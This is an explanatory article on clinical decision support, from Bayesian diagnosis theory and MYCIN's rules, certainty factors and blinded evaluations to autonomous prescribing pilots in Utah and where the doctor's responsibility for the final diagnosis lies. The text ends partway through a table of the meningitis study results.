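# Clinical decision support systems from MYCIN to language models, and the doctor's responsibility for the final diagnosis

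## What is a clinical decision support system, and what is the doctor's final responsibility?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Suppose a man of 46 comes to an emergency department at night with a sharp pain on the right side of his chest that gets worse when he breathes in. A trainee doctor enters his age, pulse, symptoms and history into the hospital's program, which lists pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, as the top diagnosis. She thinks he has bruised a rib instead, because he fell off a ladder two days ago and the pain returns when she presses on one rib. She, not the program, must decide whether to order a scan for a clot, which means hours of waiting, a dose of radiation and an injection of dye, or to send him home with painkillers. Either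 way, her diagnosis goes into the record, and she will be asked to explain it if it is wrong.

Doctors have worked with these programs since the early 1970s, when a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised on infections. Nearly all of them have left the doctor with final diagnostic responsibility, which is the duty to make the final judgement on a diagnosis and answer for it. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on both the program and the doctor. If the program is right more often than the trainee, her power to overrule it will harm some patients. If she tends to accept whatever it lists, her review adds little.

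In the traditional design described by Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, software matches one patient's characteristics against a computerized store of medical knowledge and presents the result to the clinician, who decides. This link to one patient distinguishes such a system from a reference work. Unlike a textbook chapter on lung clots, a warning that a patient's new drug interacts badly with one he already takes counts as decision support. Most of the software in use is of this simpler kind, providing drug alerts, reminders or standard sets of orders. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that 41% of American hospitals with electronic records had some form of decision support in 2013. Fewer programs suggest diagnoses, and as of 2020 these had had less influence than the rest.

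The theory behind them goes back to July 1959, when Robert Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, and the radiologist Lee Lusted published an article in the journal *Science*. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, treated a doctor's reasoning as something one could write down in mathematics, and they drew on three branches of it. Symbolic logic narrows the field to the diseases that are compatible with what the doctor has found. Probability then ranks the diseases that remain, by Bayes' theorem:

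P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) / P(findings)

The chance that a patient with these findings has the disease depends on how often the disease produces such findings, how common the disease is, and how common the findings are among all patients. Value theory, the third branch, helps to choose a treatment by weighing how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The method did not require a computer, since the article also taught doctors to build a diagnostic database out of edge-notched cards, according to History of Information's *Robert Ledley Begins Expert Systems for Medical Diagnosis*. In a companion paper that November, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) discussed the computers themselves and conceded that few studies had appeared and that much work remained in testing the methods under practical conditions.

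### Four ways of reaching an output

The trainee's program could have arrived at "pulmonary embolism" by quite different routes, and the route affects what she can check.

A clinical decision support system may apply written rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, give the general form: when the evidence supports both A and B, the program may infer that it also supports C. A program that reasons from expert knowledge written down in this way is called an expert system. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to the patient. Hospitals use simple rules of this type to flag drug interactions and allergies. The 2025 review *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* reports that rule-based systems are still the majority. A doctor can read a rule and object to it, but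 a rule covers only the situations its writer foresaw.

A statistical formula works with numbers instead. Researchers follow a large group of patients, estimate how much each factor contributes to the risk, and fix those weights in an equation. *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention* gives the example of SCORE2, a European equation for the risk of heart disease and stroke. The same inputs always produce the same output, and anyone with the equation can repeat the calculation by hand. For the man with chest pain, a formula might add points for a fast pulse, recent surgery or an earlier clot.

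Developers build models for images or records by feeding a program thousands of past cases with known answers, such as heart tracings that specialists have already read, instead of writing rules or choosing factors one by one. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The program can pick up patterns that no expert has described, but its internal numbers mean little to a human reader. This is why Sutton and colleagues list the difficulty of understanding the logic among the main problems of such systems. Models predicting outcomes such as sepsis also often performed worse when hospitals tried them on patients unlike those in the training data, according to *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, a review of AI in infectious disease.

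A large language model is also a trained model, but it is trained on enormous amounts of text and produces text as output. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from everything that came before. It can therefore process the trainee's notes as she wrote them, including the detail about the ladder, whereas older software required users to tick boxes. If its answer includes the words "80% likely", the model may have generated that figure in the same way as the rest of the sentence, without calculating the risk, unless its developers have connected it to a formula that does the calculation.

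Reviewers often sort these systems into two classes, knowledge-based and non-knowledge-based, but they disagree about where statistical methods belong. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* groups Bayesian models with written rules as knowledge-based, because people encode the knowledge in them explicitly, whereas Sutton and colleagues group statistical pattern recognition with machine learning as non-knowledge-based. Different kinds of system can also be combined. Writing rules takes a lot of work, since clinicians and developers have to discuss each one repeatedly, so Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, prompted several language models to draft the rules for a triage system. A hospital that adopted such a draft would still be running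 a rule-based system, even though a language model had written the rules.

### Advice and autonomous action

A program can be advisory or autonomous regardless of how it reaches its output. The trainee's program is advisory because its list has no effect until she acts on it. An autonomous system, as defined here, is one whose result takes effect before any clinician has reviewed it. A set of three if-then rules could be autonomous, and the most advanced language model could be limited to giving advice.

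The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set American doctors use to bill for their services, provides a finer scale. The association's editorial panel revised it in May 2026. Software is assistive if it supplies clinically relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the doctor, for instance by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. It is augmentative if it derives a new measure, such as a risk score, without drawing a conclusion. It is autonomous if it interprets the data and reaches a conclusion independently. The appendix divides autonomous software into three levels according to what the doctor can still do. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and the doctor must accept or reject it. At Level II, an action is pending, and the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, the software starts the treatment itself and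 continues unless the doctor steps in.

The billing codes therefore use "autonomous" more broadly than the stricter sense above. Level I is advice, and Level II is the doubtful case because a doctor who misses the alert while busy with another patient has in effect agreed.

Pilots in Utah show how easily a system can cross from advising a practitioner to acting on its own. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a program from the company Doctronic as an autonomous agent that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Yet about three months after the launch, the state's page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. The Hungarian news site Origo reported the same in October 2026, in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges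 intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* While that stage lasts, Doctronic's program is only an adviser, although it is described as autonomous.

In a second Utah pilot, which began in October 2026, the change follows a timetable. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. The app becomes autonomous at patient 101, perhaps with no change to its code. For the next 400 patients, it sends the prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

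A third pilot already includes diagnosis. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a platform from Expect Fitness that assigns diagnosis codes for pelvic floor conditions from a patient's questionnaire answers and drafts an exercise plan from the codes. Physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase.

### Authority, accountability and liability

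The common assurance about medical software that "the doctor remains responsible" can mean at least three things. Authority is the power to decide what happens to the patient next. Professional accountability is the duty to explain and defend that decision to the patient, colleagues and the licensing body, which can restrict or end the doctor's career. Legal liability means that a court can rule against the doctor, usually by ordering compensation. A family doctor who owns her practice may have all three, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them.

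In a hospital, responsibility can easily be divided among several parties. Suppose the trainee sends the man home, and he returns the next day, gravely ill with a clot in his lung. She had the authority to make that decision and was the only doctor who examined him that night. But the hardest questions in the department's inquiry go to the senior physician who was supervising her and who countersigned her note without seeing the patient. The family seeks compensation from the hospital, which employs both doctors.

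Software can further separate the parts of responsibility. According to HealthDay, Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that every prescription will still carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. From patient 101 onwards, the app chooses the cream, and the physician's review comes too late to prevent the first dose. The patient can ask the named clinician about the prescription, but that clinician has no say in the choice, and the name does not settle who would pay for an injury. The stakes are low with acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but they would be much higher with a missed clot.

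### How often an alarm is right

The trainee needs to know how the program performs on patients like hers before she can decide how much its suggestion should count. In an example with invented figures, the program has assessed 1,000 people with chest pain, and later tests have shown which of them had a clot.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags a clot | 45 | 190 | 235 |
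| Program does not flag a clot | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 760 of 950, or 80%. To interpret a flag, the trainee needs the first row, which shows that 45 of the 235 flagged patients had a clot. This share, 19%, is the positive predictive value, and it means that about four flags in five were false alarms.

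The positive predictive value changes with the patients even when the program stays the same. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have a clot, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 270 true flags and 140 false ones, and a flag would be right 66% of the time. This is Bayes' theorem again, with head counts in place of probabilities. A single figure for "accuracy" hides the effect, and so does a sensitivity quoted alone. (A likelihood ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, lets a doctor make the adjustment for one patient.)

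Developers can also raise one measure by lowering the other. If they lower the threshold for raising a flag, the program will catch some of the five missed clots but add to the 190 false alarms. For a program that prints a list of possible diagnoses, sensitivity usually means the share of cases in which the right disease appears anywhere on the list, so a longer list raises sensitivity. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, diagnostic programs have been designed to favour sensitivity over specificity, and a doctor who investigated everything on their lists would expose patients to undue risk.

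### Two ways of misusing advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The trainee would show the first form if she dropped her own sound diagnosis of a bruised rib and ordered the scan only because the clot was at the top of the list. The second form is harder to notice. If the man had been bleeding from an injured spleen and the program's list had left that out, she might never have thought of it. Language models may strengthen this bias because their suggestions come in fluent prose, and *A roadmap for medical large language models* warns that plausible suggestions can influence clinical judgement when given without the proper context.

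Doctors make the opposite error, under-reliance, when they reject or ignore correct machine advice. Sutton and colleagues describe one cause, alert fatigue, in which a system produces so many unimportant warnings that doctors begin to dismiss them all. In the table, a doctor who dismisses all 235 flags will be right for 190 patients, but the other 45 have a clot. Because she is usually right, she will think she is doing well, which makes the habit hard to correct by urging her to heed the warnings.

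Both definitions depend on whether the advice was right, which the trainee cannot know at the bedside. Her disagreement with the program therefore cannot yet be called an error of either kind. She might have excellent reasons for overruling it and still be wrong, or accept its advice without thinking and be right. To find out whether doctors accept such advice too often or too rarely, researchers have to give many of them advice already known to be right or wrong, and count how often they follow each kind.

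## How did MYCIN reach its advice?

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Work on it began at Stanford University in about 1972. Stanley Cohen, head of clinical pharmacology at the medical school, was already developing a program that warned of drug interactions. He had sought help from Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and had taken on Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had just learned about artificial intelligence in a course. Shortliffe built the first version of MYCIN for his dissertation, while Cohen and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, supplied the medical knowledge. The team could not find a suitable acronym, so Axline suggested the ending shared by the names of many antibiotics, such as erythromycin.

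According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group first planned a monitor that would check antibiotic prescriptions and warn the doctor about bad ones. This would have required linking the three Stanford computers that held the pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology data. The monitor would also have needed expert knowledge of antibiotics to identify bad prescriptions. A program with that knowledge could just as well advise a doctor who typed in the facts at a terminal, so the group built an adviser modelled on the infectious disease specialists whom other doctors consult.

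When a doctor suspects a blood infection, she sends a sample to the laboratory, where technicians try to grow the organism. They usually need 24 to 48 hours or more to identify it, and testing which drugs kill it also takes a day or two. A very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to judge which organisms might be responsible and choose drugs that will cover them. She bases this on the patient's history and the few things the laboratory can report early, such as the organism's shape and how it takes up a dye.

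Many doctors did this badly. The MYCIN team cited a 1972 study of a 500-bed community hospital in which 340 patients were receiving such drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Among patients who needed treatment but were treated irrationally, the most common mistake was prescribing a drug unsuited to their condition.

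MYCIN first dealt with blood infections and later with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, when the team stopped work on its medical knowledge.

### From the goal to the questions

A doctor could read MYCIN's rules without knowing programming. Cohen (1977) gave an example in *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases*, a federal research grant application: if the organism is Gram-negative (a standard dye test turns it pink), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN printed "strongly suggestive" for a strength of 0.8 or more, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below that.

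MYCIN's inference engine selected rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the goal and working back to the facts needed to reach it. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter condensed from his 1976 book, every consultation began with the goal rule. Its two conditions were that some organism required treatment and that the program had also considered organisms that no culture had yet shown. If both held, the program was to list the drugs that might work and pick the best.

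At the start, the program could not determine whether the first condition was true, so it looked up the rules that could settle it. Under one rule, an organism required treatment if it was associated with significant disease. The program then had to establish whether the organism was significant, because bacteria also live harmlessly on the skin or get into a sample by accident. Another rule treated an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where the sample had come from, so the program prompted the doctor for this information.

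The program repeated this procedure for each condition of each rule it tried. When a condition failed, it dropped the rule and skipped the questions that the remaining conditions would have required, so the questions varied from patient to patient. For laboratory results, it asked the doctor first and used its rules only if she did not know. For matters that a clinician would have to infer, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first. Shortliffe made one exception to the strict order. Doctors were annoyed when the basic questions did not come first, so the program began by asking for the patient's name, age, sex and race, even if no rule needed them yet.

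The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, an appendix to Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book, shows how this looked to the user. The patient was a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated for meningitis in early 1977 without MYCIN's help. In the session, the user answers 43 questions about him. A culture of his spinal fluid was still pending, and nobody had seen any organism in the fluid under the microscope, so the diagnosis had to come from his history, examination and other tests.

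In question 35, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. It had already established the first five conditions of Rule 545: he had meningitis, it was bacterial, no organism had shown up on the stain, neurosurgery was not a relevant part of his history, and he was more than ten days old. Hospital infection was the sixth condition, and once the user answered yes, the rule supplied evidence for several organisms, including *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.75 and *Klebsiella* with 0.5. In question 39, the program asked whether he had serious burns. He did, which strengthened the evidence for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often infects burns.

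The program then printed four organisms that the treatment should cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, now called the pneumococcus. It marked all four as based only on clinical evidence. MYCIN therefore produced a list rather than a single diagnosis. The list included very likely organisms as well as less likely ones that, if present, would make a real difference to the choice of drug.

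### Adding up uncertain evidence

Cohen and Axline rarely stated their rules as certainties. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, they used phrases such as "lends credence to" to explain what a finding meant. The builders first planned to express these phrases as probabilities and combine them using Bayes' theorem, but nobody had collected the figures this required. They used the certainty factor instead, a number from -1 to +1. A value of +1 means the evidence proves a conclusion, -1 means it disproves it, and 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against it is equal. The experts who wrote each rule chose its number.

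The doctor could also say how certain she was of her answers. If she was fairly sure that an organism was an enterococcus, she could type the name followed by an 8 in brackets, which the program treated as 0.8. Shortliffe chose whole numbers partly to discourage doctors from reading them as probabilities.

The arithmetic had four steps:

- When a rule has several conditions, the certainty of the whole set is that of its least certain member.
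- If this value is 0.2 or less, the program drops the rule.
- Otherwise it multiplies the value by the strength of the rule.
- If two rules support the same conclusion with values x and y, the combined value is x + y(1 - x).

Suppose a doctor is certain that an organism is Gram-positive, round and growing in chains. An actual MYCIN rule then supports streptococcus with a certainty of 0.7. A second rule, invented for this example, also supports streptococcus. It has a strength of 0.8 and two conditions, with certainties of 0.9 and 0.5. MYCIN multiplies the lower certainty by the rule's strength, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Together, the two rules give streptococcus a certainty of 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 - 0.7) = 0.82.

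The last formula makes more sense in terms of doubt. In the original definition, a supporting certainty factor was the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removed:

CF = [P(disease | evidence) - P(disease)] / [1 - P(disease)]

The first rule removes 70% of the doubt about streptococcus. The second removes 40% of the remaining 30%, or another 12 points. As more rules agree, the total approaches 1 but never passes it. It can rise quickly, though, since ten separate rules with a value of only 0.1 each combine to give 0.65.

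The numbers in the printed consultation fit the same arithmetic. Rule 545 supports *E. coli* at 0.75, and the program's list of evidence that the meningitis was bacterial ends at 0.98. The product is 0.735, which rounds to the 0.74 that the program later reported for *E. coli* from this rule.

The 0.2 cut-off was meant to stop the program from asking questions to test rules that could hardly affect the outcome. It had a larger effect than the program's builders intended, because a conclusion that fell to 0.2 or below counted as unknown in every rule that depended on it.

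Opposing evidence exposed the trouble. The original program kept separate totals for and against each conclusion and subtracted one from the other. If a third rule had counted against streptococcus at 0.3, the result would have been 0.82 - 0.3 = 0.52, which looks reasonable. But suppose that eight or nine rules support a conclusion and bring its total to 0.999, and a single rule opposes it at 0.8. Subtraction leaves 0.199, just under the cut-off, so one contrary finding cancels all the others. This occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the project, replaced the subtraction with a new formula for values of opposite sign:

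combined value = (x + y) / (1 - the smaller of |x| and |y|)

For the streptococcus example, this gives (0.82 - 0.3) / (1 - 0.3) = 0.74. In the extreme case it gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99, so the program keeps the conclusion. The change also let the program store one running total for each conclusion instead of two.

### Did the numbers make sense?

Critics found that MYCIN's certainty factor model still relied on probability theory. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a shortened version of a 1976 paper, Adams showed that a substantial part of the model follows from ordinary probability if one assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, both in the whole population and among patients who have the disease.

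That assumption limits the numbers an expert can assign, but nobody had told the experts about these limits. Adams worked out a case in which one patient in eleven has the disease. If one finding supports the disease at 0.7, a second independent finding cannot support it at more than about 0.04, because the probability of disease would then exceed 100%. Yet MYCIN's experts wrote each rule separately and could give both findings 0.7.

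Adams also objected to using certainty factors to rank diagnoses. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90%, and of another from 20% to 80%. The first disease gets a certainty factor of 0.5 because the evidence removes half of the existing doubt. The second gets 0.75 and ranks higher, although the patient is more likely to have the first. The factor measures how much the evidence has changed belief in a disease, but a doctor deciding what to treat needs to know how probable the disease now is.

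David Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), found a further fault in certainty factors, which was that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. He proposed redefining the factors to fit the formulas, and showed that they would then be likelihood ratios on a different scale. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it.

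One suitable conversion turns a supporting factor x into a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 - x), so the factors of 0.7 and 0.4 in the streptococcus example become 3.33 and 1.67. Their product is 5.56, which converts back to 0.82. An opposing factor of 0.3 becomes a ratio of 0.7, and 5.56 × 0.7 = 3.89, which converts back to 0.74. Van Melle's formula, adopted to stop one contrary finding from cancelling many others, gives the same answer as multiplying likelihood ratios.

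Multiplying them is correct only if the findings are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Findings often occur together. In the printed consultation, two rules supported *E. coli*. They shared four conditions, but one also depended on the infection having started in hospital and the other on the white cell count in the blood. People with abnormal blood counts are more likely than others to be in hospital already, so the second rule probably added less new information than the formula assumed.

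MYCIN's builders conceded much of this. Shortliffe had made several of the same points in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper was published, and had outlined five alternative models. He favoured one that would have accounted for how common each disease was. The team never adopted it, partly because they lacked time but mainly because MYCIN was already making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask an expert for one number per rule, even if a sounder method would have needed two or more.

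They answered the ranking objection on medical grounds. When there are many possible organisms, each is improbable before any evidence comes in, so a certainty factor comes close to an ordinary probability. MYCIN also treated for a group of leading candidates, so the exact order within the group mattered less. This defence does not cover everything the program reasoned about, because one answer to a yes-or-no question must have a probability of at least 50% from the start.

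They answered with an experiment in 1979. William Clancey, then a student on the project, and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by running ten meningitis cases with every rule's certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. On a five-step scale, for example, the only positive values allowed were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Steps from 0 to 1 | Cases (of 10) with the same drugs | Cases (of 10) with the same organisms |
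|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |

Even when the rules could use only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the program chose the same drugs in seven cases out of ten, although its list of organisms changed in nine. This is good evidence that MYCIN did not depend on finely tuned numbers, but weaker evidence for the model itself, because the test covered only ten cases and measured whether the advice stayed the same, not whether it was right. The builders' explanation was that one antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, so an error in naming the organism often does not harm the treatment. In a specialty where each diagnosis needs its own remedy, the same errors would lead to the wrong treatment. Adams had thought that MYCIN succeeded because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and had expected the model to do worse in many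 other fields.

The team argued about how precise the numbers could be. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, used small values such as 0.05 and 0.1, which were too low to count alone but could add up to more than the 0.2 needed. In a February 1976 e-mail, Clancey objected that nobody had a firm sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. Jan Aikins, another member, doubted that medicine was exact enough for such fine distinctions. She also feared that strict definitions would invite disagreement, since East Coast infectious disease experts would probably not accept Stanford's figures.

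A certainty factor could also include a judgement about danger. The rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas* left out several other organisms that infect burned patients, and it gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's certainty factor of 0.5 therefore combined how likely the organism was with how bad it would be to miss it, and a doctor who read it as a 50% chance would have been mistaken.

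In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the limits of certainty factors and recommended replacing them with belief networks. These networks can record explicitly which findings depend on which others and use ordinary probabilities throughout.

### Choosing the drugs

Once it had its list of organisms, MYCIN used a separate procedure to choose the treatment. For each organism, it had a list of drugs and the share of samples at Stanford's hospital that each drug had stopped in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin each scored 0.96, carbenicillin 0.65 and sulfisoxazole 0.64. Unlike the numbers it used to identify organisms, these were measured frequencies, and another hospital could replace them with its own. If the laboratory had already tested the patient's own organism, MYCIN used that result instead.

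In the early version that Shortliffe described, MYCIN compared drugs by how likely each was to work, whether the patient was already taking it, and how experts ranked drugs that were otherwise equal. It treated two drugs as practically the same if their scores were within 0.05 of each other. It then checked for reasons not to give the preferred drug and looked for ways to cover several organisms with as few drugs as possible. Shortliffe called this procedure somewhat arbitrary, and the team later revised it.

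For the man with meningitis, the program first prompted the user for his allergies, kidney function and weight. It recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated for his weight of 70 kg, and warned against mixing the two in the same intravenous bottle because one can inactivate the other. The user then requested the next best choice and ruled out ampicillin. The program replaced it with penicillin, kept the gentamicin, and rated the two treatments as equivalent.

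MYCIN selected drugs separately from diagnosing the infection, so the doctor could accept its diagnosis but reject its drugs, or supply her own diagnosis and use the program to select the drugs.

### What WHY and HOW printed

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY instead of answering. When the user did so at question 35, MYCIN first restated the WHY in its own terms, as a question about why it mattered whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. It then printed Rule 545 in English, showing the five conditions already established and the one still open, followed by the organisms the rule would support and its author, Yu.

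Each condition had a number, and the user could type HOW and that number to ask where the condition had come from. When the user typed HOW 2.5 to ask how the program had established that the patient was more than ten days old, the program replied that the user had given the patient's age as 34 in answer to question 2. When the user typed HOW 2.3 to ask why the program took the meningitis to be bacterial, it printed seven rule numbers with a value beside each. To understand this reply, the user would have had to look up the rules, which the program also allowed.

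The user could enter WHY repeatedly. In response to the question about burns, the first WHY produced the rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas*. The second returned to the goal rule, one level up, and showed that the program needed the likely organisms to choose a treatment. After the consultation, the user could ask further questions in simple English, such as why the program had treated for *E. coli*, and could request each rule's justification and a reference to the literature.

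Doctors could therefore inspect MYCIN's reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the chapter on this feature, describes the basic technique as printing the rules that had led to an action, provided that they adequately showed why it was taken. The advice came from the same rules, so a doctor who objected to one was objecting to something that had affected the result. One rule counted a patient's race as part of the evidence against a particular fungus. MYCIN printed the rule with Yu's name, a two-line justification and a reference to a 1976 journal article, so that a doctor who doubted the claim could see who had made it and look up the support.

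However, MYCIN's explanations did not go beyond its rules. A rule linking hospital infection to *E. coli* did not contain the biology behind the link, and WHY could not supply it. The builders acknowledged in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their book, that the program did not mark whether a rule expressed a cause, a definition, a statistical pattern or an expert's habit. A doctor could check that MYCIN had applied its rules to the facts she had given, but to judge whether a rule was true, she needed medical knowledge of her own or time to read the reference.

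### A consultant whose advice the doctor could refuse

The MYCIN team wanted a program that doctors would be comfortable with, and doctors were used to asking specialists for advice. A human consultant sees the patient at the treating doctor's request, gives an opinion and explains it, and the treating doctor writes the prescription. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) examined the design in terms of this consultant role and discussed the constraints the role placed on a program.

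In MYCIN's printed sessions, the doctor starts the consultation and can end it at any point. If she changes an earlier answer, the program reconsiders the case from the beginning. It presents its treatment under the words "my preferred therapy recommendation" and then offers its next choice. MYCIN could not send an order to the pharmacy.

Cohen's grant application connected this freedom to the explanations. He wrote that they should let the doctor check the reasoning and "modify (or reject) the advice" if she thought a step was unjustified. Shortliffe built a similar restraint into the choice of drugs. If the doctor had already started a drug that might work, the program did "not insist on a change in therapy", even when it would otherwise have recommended a different drug.

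Unlike a human consultant, MYCIN could not examine the patient and worked only from what the doctor typed. Some questions required facts, such as a temperature or a date, while others required her judgement, such as whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The builders admitted they could not guarantee that the doctor and whoever wrote the rule meant the same thing by such a word. A wrong or misunderstood answer could produce a bad recommendation even when the rules were sound, so the doctor was partly responsible for the advice before she saw it.

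In a second session in the appendix, MYCIN's recommendation differed from the user's. The patient was a girl of three and a half with meningitis, and this time the user supplied the diagnosis by listing a virus and two bacteria as the possible causes. MYCIN recommended ampicillin with chloramphenicol for the bacteria. The user then entered carbenicillin, the drug he or she would have prescribed for both bacteria. The program found no reason why the girl could not take it, but ranked it second choice for one bacterium and third for the other, called the prescription "not optimal" and advised against it. The user then ended the session by typing STOP.

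## How good was MYCIN's advice, and why did it stay out of the clinic?

When MYCIN's drug advice differed from a doctor's, as it did for the girl with meningitis, there was usually no right answer to check against. A laboratory might later identify the bacterium, but that would not show whether the prescription had been sensible on the evidence available at the time. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book, gives the example of a program that recommends treatment for four likely organisms when the patient turns out to have a fifth, so rare that the experts had not expected it either. Recovery is also a poor test, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others improve on the wrong drug. The MYCIN team therefore asked specialists to judge the program's advice, and counted it as correct if they agreed with it, even if it later proved wrong.

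### The blood infection studies

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of blood infection through the program, correcting its rules whenever they found a problem. Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed, but the group thought their praise was too weak a basis for reporting the work, so Shortliffe designed a formal test for his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division each ran one case through MYCIN and then read printouts of 14 more. The printouts included questions about whether the program had been right to treat the patient, had identified the organisms, and had chosen suitable drugs.

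The judges' approval rate was just under 75%. The team found this encouraging but low for an expert program, and did not know how a human specialist would have scored. The judges complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a typescript of questions and answers. They also knew that the advice came from a computer, and seemed to judge it more strictly than they would have judged a colleague's. Some critics wanted judges from outside Stanford, because prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region.

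In a second study in the mid-1970s, the team gave ten judges, five from Stanford and five from other centres, copies of 15 patients' charts up to the point of treatment. Approval was again about 75%, although the rules had improved considerably since Shortliffe's test. These judges also knew that they were assessing a program. One doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and thought that only someone who saw the patient could judge.

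The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used the program, but now began to wonder whether anyone could reach that figure. An approval rate of 75% might mean that MYCIN was wrong in a quarter of cases, or that specialists reject about a quarter of all advice, including each other's. To find out which, the researchers had to ask the same judges to rate prescriptions written by people as well, without telling them which ones were MYCIN's.

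### The blinded meningitis study

They did this with meningitis. The results appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 1979 as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, and *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) gives the details.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The researchers required that no more than three be viral and that the ten include tuberculosis, a fungal infection, and bacterial infections both with and without organisms visible under the microscope. A summary of each case gave the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and course of illness before treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN on these summaries alone and made no changes to the program.

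Eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project prescribed from the same summaries: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a senior fellow in the field, a senior resident and a senior medical student. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Including MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the county hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

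Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The researchers asked each judge to write down his own treatment for a case before rating the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a uniform format. The judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative. With ten prescribers and ten cases, the eight judges produced 800 ratings.

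| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
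| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
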